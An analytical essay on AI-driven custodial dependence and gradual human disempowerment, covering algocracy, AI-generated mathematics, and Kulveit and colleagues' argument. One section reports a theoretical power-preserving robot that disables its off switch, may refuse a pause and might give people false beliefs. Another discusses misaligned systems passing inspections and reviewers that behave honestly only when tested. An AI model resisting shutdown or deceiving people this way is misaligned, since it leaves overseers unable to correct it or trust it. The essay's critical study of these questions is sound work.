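Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that could run on the records of a working system. It compares how often people get what they are pursuing with how often they would get it by chance, and uses the difference to calculate a minimum for how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals. In two hypothetical towns, each resident has one of four possible wishes and gets it 90 percent of the time. In the first town, a typical outcome satisfies only one of the four wishes, so residents would get their wish 25 percent of the time by chance, and the minimum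 is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. In the second, the systems supply so much that a typical outcome satisfies 3.6 of the four wishes whatever anyone asks for. Residents would therefore get their wish 90 percent of the time by chance, and the minimum is 0. Residents of both towns are equally satisfied, but in the second their success is no evidence that their wishes made any difference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the check only for monitoring, because a system rewarded on its own measurements would corrupt them.

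### AI built to preserve human power

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to have human power as their objective, instead of comfort or profit. Their formula for adding up power across a population protects the people who have least. At one setting, if a person with one bit of power loses it, no gain, however large, to three others who also started with one bit can make up for the loss.

They then work out mathematically how a robot with this objective would behave in simple situations. It would make binding promises so people could plan around it. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. For example, if people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time and value each step at 99 percent of the one before, the robot would ask once before acting. It would also keep menus short enough for people to cope with.

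The menu result is less reassuring in detail. If someone is twenty times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item, the formula at the recommended setting gives 19 items as the best menu length. They would then pick the item they wanted only about 53 percent of the time. Most people would probably prefer a shorter list.

A result about off switches matters more for custodial dependence. In most versions of the model, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power that its help gives them. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people would lose too much power during the pause. The more a society depends on the robot, the more reason the robot has to refuse even a pause. In the town, where a week without the systems would leave people hungry, it might well refuse in order to protect the residents' power.

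Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. They suggest making the robot assume that it could at any time start acting randomly, or even against human power, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. This is all theory about toy models, and they call for independent attempts to find its faults.

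An AI that protects one person's influence can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants in a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each assistant served a user while a bystander acted independently. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted how often the bystander had less influence than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

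| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a goal involving the bystander. One stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander so often because its movements interfered with their plans for the user. The empowerment-maximising assistants expected it to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

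The simulated people followed fixed rules for finding their way and, unlike real people, couldn't complain, bargain or learn to avoid the assistant. Still, the experiment shows how AI systems could each serve their own user faithfully while reducing everyone else's influence.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes harder with more bystanders. Somebody also has to decide how much each person's influence should count.

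## What people would have to understand, and what happens when nobody does

To steer a system, people need at least a rough idea of what will happen if they change it, but they don't need to know everything about it. A person can know how to use a system, why it produces its results, or whether those results are good without knowing the other two.

People can understand a blood pressure tablet from the town's clinic in different ways. The patient knows to swallow one each morning. A pharmacologist can explain every step of the chemistry that lowers blood pressure, but may not know whether the tablet prevents strokes. A statistician who has compared ten thousand patients on the tablet with ten thousand on a dummy pill may know that it prevents strokes without knowing how.

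Evaluating results lets people notice when something has gone wrong, and explaining them lets people work out what to change. The town's residents use their systems fluently and can evaluate some of the results, such as whether the bread arrives and is any good. But they can't evaluate the storage site, because they don't know what it is for, and nobody can explain the budget that pays for it.

### Aircraft, economies and knowledge that no person has

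Nobody understands the whole of a modern airliner, let alone the economy, and most people fly and shop without worrying about it. It isn't obvious why the same ignorance should be alarming in the future.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that understanding what an AI system produces may take "a village of mathematicians", as some human mathematics already does.

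Knowledge of how an airliner works is spread among many people. One engineer can explain the turbine blades, another the wing and a third the autopilot, and others know how the parts fit together. After a crash, investigators can go from one specialist to the next until they find the fault. The figures in the town's budget, however, come from forecasts and contracts that no person has ever gone through, so an investigator would have no specialist to ask.

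The economy is a harder case. A baker knows why she raised her prices, and her supplier knows why flour cost more, but millions of such decisions can produce a recession whose exact cause nobody can identify afterwards. Some of the knowledge that would be missing in the town is therefore already missing today. People still understand the parts, though, so they can investigate, argue about causes and try a remedy.

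Knowing how the parts of a system work is not always enough. Forster's specialists couldn't save the Machine because nobody could put their knowledge together. But people can sometimes gain the knowledge they lack later. Nguyen's village could study an AI system's work after the fact, provided that enough people are able and willing to, and that the system doesn't produce new work faster than they can study it.

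### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Suppose a court in the town correctly rules against a resident, but nobody can tell her the real reasons. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that such decisions lack something important even when their results are good.

Danaher took the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh. In an algocracy, algorithms structure what people can do, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Danaher had in mind governments that use algorithms to sort the data behind their decisions, often with an official still nominally in charge, rather than computers that seize power. He set aside the worry that such systems collect data in secret and focused on opacity, meaning that people can't follow the reasoning even when nobody is hiding it.

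The missing quality is legitimacy, which public decisions need to have rightful authority over people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises much of the writing on automated decisions for using this idea without engaging with political philosophers' work on it. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results, and others only by its own features, such as whether the people it affects can take part. Danaher, who does engage with this work, thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could torture witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure counted, nobody could criticise a respectful process that predictably led to disaster.

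He modelled his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If some decisions really are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it seems to follow that those people should decide. Estlund resists this because the reasons for a decision must be ones that the people it binds can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely than experts to meet that requirement. His argument has two premises:

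1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Neither premise requires bad results. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The system wastes less and turns over stock faster than a human arrangement. The workers know roughly why it exists, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could gradually make government resemble the warehouse.

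Danaher argues that when the state enforces a decision, treating citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind it. For him, a rough understanding isn't enough, such as knowing that a program picks out likely tax evaders but not which details of a tax return it looks for. He doesn't ask citizens to follow every calculation, but he leaves open how much they must grasp between the general purpose and the fine detail, and the strength of his argument depends heavily on the answer.

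Governments might instead use only systems that people can understand. Danaher accepts that this is possible in principle but sees three obstacles. Companies and state agencies keep many of their algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems develop their own rules from data, and their programmers often can't say why a system gave a particular answer. And each new algorithm becomes entangled with older ones, so even someone who understood it perfectly might not understand what the whole system does.

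Citizens already defer to experts about public decisions whose reasons they don't understand, and few people think this makes all government illegitimate. Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise that people should improve on if they can, and that algorithms may widen the gap between those who understand and those who don't. His argument is stronger against the town's systems than against present governments, because the town has no human experts to consult, whereas a citizen today can usually find a second expert who disagrees with the first.

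Danaher also considers what people would lose by getting rid of the algorithms. Tax agencies have too few staff to spot every connection between sets of financial data, and better tax collection pays for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated decisions can also be fairer, because they leave less room for officials' unconscious bias against minorities. Danaher is more cautious, since programmers can build their own biases into a system. But he concludes that the loss of understanding has to be weighed against the gains, and he doesn't recommend dismantling the systems.

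Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions whether opacity is the real problem. On this view, opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of people's rights and of the duties rulers owe them. For example, an official who won't explain why she refused a building permit may deny the applicant a fair appeal. But algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them.

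One answer is that the applicant's right to a reason is a right against the state, whether an official or a program makes the decision. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, Seth Lazar similarly holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. This answer works well while there are officials who could have chosen a different system. But in the town, no official can supply the reasons or change the system, so it is hard to say who is violating the residents' rights. Someone who accepts Danaher's premise that people must understand public decisions would still condemn the arrangement, but someone who judges governments only by their results would not.

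### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians recently got what they asked for without understanding it, on a small scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

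About 45 percent of the papers, though none of those three, came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader who doesn't understand it can still be confident that the conclusion follows. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists several things a person has to check first, beginning with what the code actually proves.

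Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody will be able to prove it. An expert would easily spot this mistake, but a subtler one could produce a provable statement that differs in meaning from its title.

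Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38, or 13 percent, have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

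Even reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, Nguyen's example. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem from them. The AI company Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

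By then many mathematicians were worried about more than errors. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solve a famous problem, others spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until it fits into a textbook, and some of the ideas eventually reach the whole population. The medallists feared that large numbers of hurried solutions would break this "human transmission chain". More than 7,000 people signed the paper within a week.

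In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of the letter but not with its ranking of goals. He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems to understand, others seek understanding mainly to solve problems, and neither group is wrong. A mathematician who mostly wants to know whether a conjecture is true could be satisfied with a correct proof she can't follow, but one who wants to know why it is true might still have years of reading ahead.

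In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) writes that fewer economists may keep their field's main ideas in their heads once they can get the right answer from an AI. He finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits for economic science.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, found that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027 it therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. An AI may help with the slides, but a human author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

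A recording is an imperfect test, because viewers can't ask questions and an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, but it still makes someone spend time with the ideas. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, even though no author could submit more than five. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. The committee could manage that, but checking the proofs takes far longer.

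### From proofs to budgets

Governments could also get correct answers that nobody can explain. A program might predict hospital admissions better than any official, and hospitals could use its forecasts without knowing how it makes them. They could check each month's forecast against the number of patients admitted.

Danaher's tax example is a little harder to check. Suppose a program picks 1,000 tax returns and human auditors find unpaid tax in 800 of them. That shows the program is good at finding evaders, but not how many it missed or whether it is passing over one group of people. To find out, the agency would have to audit some returns at random, and it would need auditors who could still do the work without the program.

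A budget is even harder to check. Lean can check a proof because somebody has written down exactly what the proof must establish. Nobody has done that for budgets, and people disagree about how much a new clinic is worth compared with lower taxes or a cleaner river. The effects may take twenty years to appear, and nobody gets to see what a different budget would have done. If a famine never comes, the town's storage site might still have been a sensible reserve, or it might have been a waste of money.

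An AI system might prove mathematically that its budget maximizes some measure of welfare. A person would then have to read the definition of that measure and decide whether it captured what people care about. If the definition ran to thousands of lines, residents would have the same trouble with it that mathematicians have with Axiom's. A mistake could also do much more harm, because the system would act on the wrong definition every year.

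### Telling an aligned system from one that only appears to be

People who can't evaluate a system's results can't tell whether it is aligned. Full shops don't prove that it is, because a misaligned system might also keep the town fed.

Suppose a resident is 90 percent sure that the systems are aligned, which is odds of 9 to 1. By the rules of probability, new evidence should change her odds only if it is more likely with aligned systems than with misaligned ones, or the reverse. If both kinds of system would keep the shops full, then full shops are not evidence either way, and her odds should still be 9 to 1 after fifty years of them.

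If the residents also had a yearly inspection with a 20 percent chance of exposing a misaligned system and no chance of wrongly flagging an aligned one, a misaligned system would have about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten in a row. Ten clean inspections would therefore raise her odds that the system is aligned to about 84 to 1, and she could be almost 99 percent sure. These figures are invented, and real inspections would not be so independent of one another, but even a weak inspection is better evidence than decades of good deliveries if it can expose misalignment that the deliveries can't reveal.

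Custodial dependence assumes that the systems are aligned, but the people living under them might never be able to establish this. Even if they had tested the systems thoroughly before handing over control, both the systems and people's wishes would keep changing, so the old results would gradually become less informative. Repeating the tests would require people who still knew how, and long reliance on the systems tends to erode that skill.

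AI could help by explaining itself. After OpenAI's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the forum Mathstodon, quoted a comment that most or perhaps all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. According to the same comment, a reader had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a better-written version of one of them and got it. Such an explanation is useful even if the reader doesn't trust its author, because a trained reader can check each step. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are hopeful about translating mathematics into a form computers can check, but they warn that doing it badly and in a rush would probably cause lasting damage.

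An explanation of the town's budget gives the residents much less to check. If the system tells them that the storage site holds grain in case of drought, they can judge whether that explanation is coherent, but a misaligned system could give an equally coherent one.

Explanations can also leave people dependent on whoever supplies them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two common approaches create problematic dependence, despite their promise of empowering individuals. The first, counterfactual explanation, tells someone what would have changed a decision, such as a slightly higher income on a loan application. The second, transparency, opens the system itself to inspection. Pamuk proposes explanations designed for public scrutiny instead.

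Residents might each want their own AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. Danaher considered this idea and found three weaknesses. Large organisations have more data than individuals. Most people can't build an assistant, so they would depend on whoever built it. And people may have to defer to the assistant to benefit much from it. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, strong players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

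Some philosophers would reply that a well-integrated assistant is part of its user's mind, as a notebook might be for someone with a poor memory, so the user understands whatever the assistant understands. Even if that is right, the assistant could be faulty without the user knowing it, just as a person can have a faulty memory without knowing it.

AI reviewers face a similar difficulty. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious faults, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of faults will get past both. But if the two come from the same company and learned from the same data, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A third AI could review the reviewers, but then somebody has to check the third. STOC allows its human reviewers to use AI but expects it to support their judgment, not replace it.

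In mathematics this regress is short, ending with the program that checks the proof and a person who reads the statement. Either can make mistakes, and Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, but many people can examine the same program and statement.

People could test an AI budget reviewer by hiding faults in a hundred sample budgets and counting how many it finds. The test would cover only the kinds of fault that people can think of, and a reviewer that recognised the test might be honest only during it. People could also have rival reviewers challenge each other's findings, and look for a disagreement small enough to settle for themselves. If one AI says the storage site is full of grain and another says it is full of computers, a resident can drive out and look. She wouldn't need to understand the rest of the budget, but she would need access to the site and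 the ability to recognise grain.

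## The argument that institutions serve people only while they need them

A resident who learns what is in the storage site still needs somebody to act on that information. Today, people who want something from a company or a government can usually withhold something it needs, such as their work, money or obedience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need these things, and that AI could end that need even if every AI system obeyed its operators.

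They set out the argument as six claims:

1. People take part in large social systems, such as economies and governments, which shape everyone's future. These systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways: on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without meaning to, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
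3. If the systems depend less on human work and thought, people lose some of their hold over them in both ways, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all become misaligned enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

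The idea has earlier versions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and end up with no business reason to protect human well-being.

A critic can object to the opening claim, because governments have always started wars and factories have always poisoned rivers. Kulveit and colleagues grant much of this, and claim only that economies and states broadly produce what people want. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours defends the claim in *Gradual disempowerment* by pointing out that humanity has grown in number, become richer and lived longer.

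That defence is probably enough, because the rest of the argument needs only the claim that institutions serve people better when they depend on them. Even the worst regimes have needed people to run them, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If institutions serve people badly while they still need them, people have more reason to worry about what happens once that need ends. The objection weakens the hope that voters will notice the problem and fix it more than it weakens this argument, since it suggests that voters are bad at fixing problems now.

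### Steering on purpose and steering by being needed

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "explicit steering" for actions people take to try to change something. These include voting out a government, boycotting a brand, going on strike, giving to charity and refusing to work in certain industries.

Implicit steering happens without anyone intending to influence the institution. If a chemical plant with two hundred workers fouls the air, some of them will leave and others will want more money to stay. A foreman who lives downwind may quietly fix the filter. The plant runs more cleanly because its workers breathe the air, even though nobody has campaigned against it. A plant staffed by AI would not face this pressure, and its owners would no longer have to worry about strikes either.

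Kulveit and colleagues think implicit steering matters more than explicit steering, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. For the same reason, nobody can test the claim directly. The best available evidence comes from places where an institution came to need people somewhat less. Political scientists have studied one such case, the oil state, for decades.

### The economy

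In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP, the value of everything the country produces, has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. (The first figure is a share of income and the second is a share of spending, so they needn't add up to 100.) People are therefore the economy's main suppliers and its main customers, and most of them can afford to buy things because they work.

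Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but an accountant still had to know which sums to do and what the answers meant. AI may be able to do the whole job, which would leave the accountant with no harder work to move on to. The economic part of the argument depends on this happening across nearly all mental work. Employers would still need people if there were large areas of work that only people could do.

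Once AI is that capable, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be the main pressure on institutions to replace people with it. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and retrain it quickly. Human workers take years to learn a trade, and their employer has to pay social security contributions and follow rules on wages and safety that have few equivalents for AI. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will also be slower than a rival that doesn't. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was far better. After that, the board would probably not overrule the AI again.

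Human skill could start to decline before AI can do the work. If a hospital expects AI to read X-rays within eight years, it has little reason to start training a radiologist whose training will take ten, and a student has little reason to apply. Eight years later the hospital is short of radiologists, so it has to use the AI even if it works less well than expected. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

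A decade of growing pay might be poor evidence that workers will be all right. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them.

AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. A company can already profit from selling something addictive, and *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the conference version of the paper, describes AI as amplifying such misalignments. A human marketing team might try ten advertisements in a month and have second thoughts about the one that works best on teenagers, while an AI that does what the company asks could try ten thousand.

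The best objection to this argument is that people can have economic power without working. A retired teacher with a pension fund owns part of hundreds of companies. If people still own the companies when AI does the work, they will own the profits and decide how to spend them. If a company spent its profits on calculations no human wanted, its shareholders could replace its managers. On this view, automation might concentrate power among people who own a lot of shares, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

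Owning companies and capital might not keep people in control. Most shareholders have very little idea what their companies are doing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't protect power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggest that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

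The first two answers support only relative disempowerment. The retired teacher doesn't know what her companies do today, but she still receives her dividends. The aristocrats lost their share of power, but a duke who had been overtaken by a cotton manufacturer was in no danger of going hungry. For the teacher to fall into poverty, somebody would have to stop honouring her claim to her shares. Courts and police enforce that claim, so whether it is honoured depends on the state.

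### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. A government that wanted motivated soldiers and a skilled workforce had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments, which helped both become democracies about two generations later.

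Taxes are the simplest of these ties. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings collects more when they are healthy, educated and productive. If AI companies produce most of the taxable income, the government can raise more revenue by looking after those companies than by looking after its citizens.

Rulers also depend on their people to serve as soldiers and police. A ruler who treats the population too harshly also mistreats the soldiers' families, and the soldiers may overthrow him or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove this risk, and might let the ruler predict and prevent protests.

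Officials can also refuse orders. A clerk told to strike a thousand names off the electoral roll may ask for the order in writing, lose the file on purpose or call a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if governments succeed in controlling them, won't resist orders out of personal conviction, and that this makes them attractive to governments. Better intent alignment makes this problem worse, because an AI that faithfully serves the ruler will carry out the order. AI developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders, but someone would have to decide which orders are unlawful.

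People could still vote, but an election changes a country only if officials carry out the result. Politicians might also come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws, and even tell them what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to look good in many ways, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They also expect it to become easier for the state to take rights away, since it would lose little if citizens stopped cooperating.

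If institutions no longer needed people, one safeguard would disappear, but institutions would stop serving people only if laws, habits and the design of the AI systems didn't provide another. For example, AI systems that carried out election results more faithfully than civil servants do would give votes more influence.

### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets much of its income from outside payments, usually for oil, so it has less need to tax its own people. If institutions serve people because they need them, we would expect rentier states to be less democratic than other states of similar wealth.

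Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with 2,183 country-year observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy. He asked whether exports of oil, gas and coal, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich industrial countries), the state's earlier score and the year.

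A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports, a typical amount of variation in the data, went with a fall of 0.49 points. Oil alone lowered the scores of the states that relied on it most, such as Kuwait, Angola and Nigeria, by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

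Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later. Allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. These tests used different sets of countries, so the percentages can't be added together, but each factor accounts for only a small part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he measured it over two or three years instead of one. Taxation may give citizens some power over a government, but this is weak evidence for it.

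A larger difficulty is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Statisticians can deal with permanent differences by comparing each country only with itself over time, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their criticism on this problem. They assembled data going back as far as 1800, used fixed effects, and found no sign that natural resources had held back democracy. They also examined 53 states that relied heavily on resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically. The other 45 had become more democratic or shown no effect.

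Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries could not show anything about oil. Until 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, in 2007 dollars. Only four countries did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the profit began to go to the state.

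If oil money lets governments ignore their people, the effect should appear only after that change, and it does. Between 1940 and 1980, states with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, states without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of states with it, and at five times the rate when the two groups were divided at $500 per person. The effect after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time, and it didn't depend on choosing one particular year for the break.

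They also found a flaw in the study of 53 states, which looked only at states with oil and didn't compare them with others. Many of these had become more democratic over time, but so had most of the world, and the states without oil had moved further toward democracy.

On this evidence, oil money probably helped autocrats stay in power after about 1980. Andersen and Ross's paper shares an author with the original study, and they fitted their explanation to data that were already known. But unlike most rival explanations, theirs predicts when the effect should begin.

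This evidence is a weaker guide to how AI would affect established democracies. Most of the research is about why autocracies stay autocratic, not whether democracies lose their freedoms. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, and the first countries to automate most of their work may well be rich democracies like these.

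Oil states test only part of the argument. Norway still taxed its workers, and even the richest Gulf monarchy needed human officers and clerks. No oil state has ever been able to do without taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

### Culture

Culture here means beliefs, habits, stories, art and anything else that people pick up from one another. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as competing to spread, somewhat as species do. Some, such as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, spread because they help people, and others because they frighten or flatter them. Until now all of them have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined every community that held it would run out of believers.

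If AI came to write, choose and pass on most of what circulates, an idea might spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it did people no good. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training material for later AI systems. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. People were still in control in this case, though, since companies noticed the pattern and now usually train their products to avoid it.

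People also tend to copy those who are doing well. If children brought up by a chatbot are miserable, the neighbours will notice and raise their own differently. This imitation doesn't require anyone to understand AI, and it could keep weeding out harmful habits no matter how many songs and essays machines produce.

Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that AI could produce and refine persuasive ideas faster than people can learn from the results. People took decades to grow wary of spam and addictive social media. A more serious weakness of imitation as a defence of human influence is that it filters out only habits that make people visibly worse off. Someone who has handed every decision to a capable AI may be rested, solvent and cheerful, and neighbours who copy her will also copy her dependence.

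### How a remedy in one place creates a problem in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the market, the state and culture can influence one another in harmful ways as well as helpful ones. People may hope that the state will restrain the market, that voters will restrain the state, and that a healthy culture will produce sensible voters. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that successfully protecting people in one area can leave them more exposed in another.

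The main example is redistribution. If people lose their wages, the government can tax the profits of AI companies and pay everybody an income. This solves the immediate problem, since people can buy food again, but it also makes citizens an expense to the government rather than a source of revenue. To use invented figures, someone who used to pay $12,000 a year in tax and use $10,000 of public services was worth $2,000 a year to the government. If she now pays nothing and receives $30,000, a government that cared only about its own accounts would be better off without her. She also takes a greater risk by joining a protest, because the government could stop her payments. People would depend on the state for what they used to get from the market, at a time when the state needed them less.

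Protecting people from one source of cultural influence could give another more power. A law against manipulative AI content would protect people from some companies, but it would also let the government decide what counts as manipulation. Giving voters more direct power over the government would limit that danger, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to whoever could sway the voters.

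Retired people are a hard case for this argument. Many do no paid work and cost the treasury more than they pay in, yet few politicians would dare to cut their pensions, because they vote and most people think they have earned their rest. So a group can stop being useful to the state without losing its income or influence. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners live among younger people whom the state does need, and who expect to be old one day. If the state needed nobody, people would have only their votes and the public's sense of fairness to protect them. Whether those would be enough is one of the main questions the argument depends on, and the examples of pensioners and oil states cannot settle it.

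### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts that AI could gradually erode human influence but thinks the mechanism is under-specified because it leaves out people's reactions. In the accounts he criticises, every feedback loop makes matters worse, the public passively watches society slide towards catastrophe, and AI arrives in much the same way everywhere.

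Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and campaigners against AI development held hunger strikes. He imagines that politics could divide between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their work or their independence to it. Psychology could push people either way, because many resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom, but they also become attached to machines. In one experiment he describes, children formed bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away.

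People's expectations of AI could matter as much as what AI does. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Many people expect a technological singularity, a threshold at which AI overtakes human abilities and transforms society. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations are strong enough to redirect AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted to prevent what it predicted.

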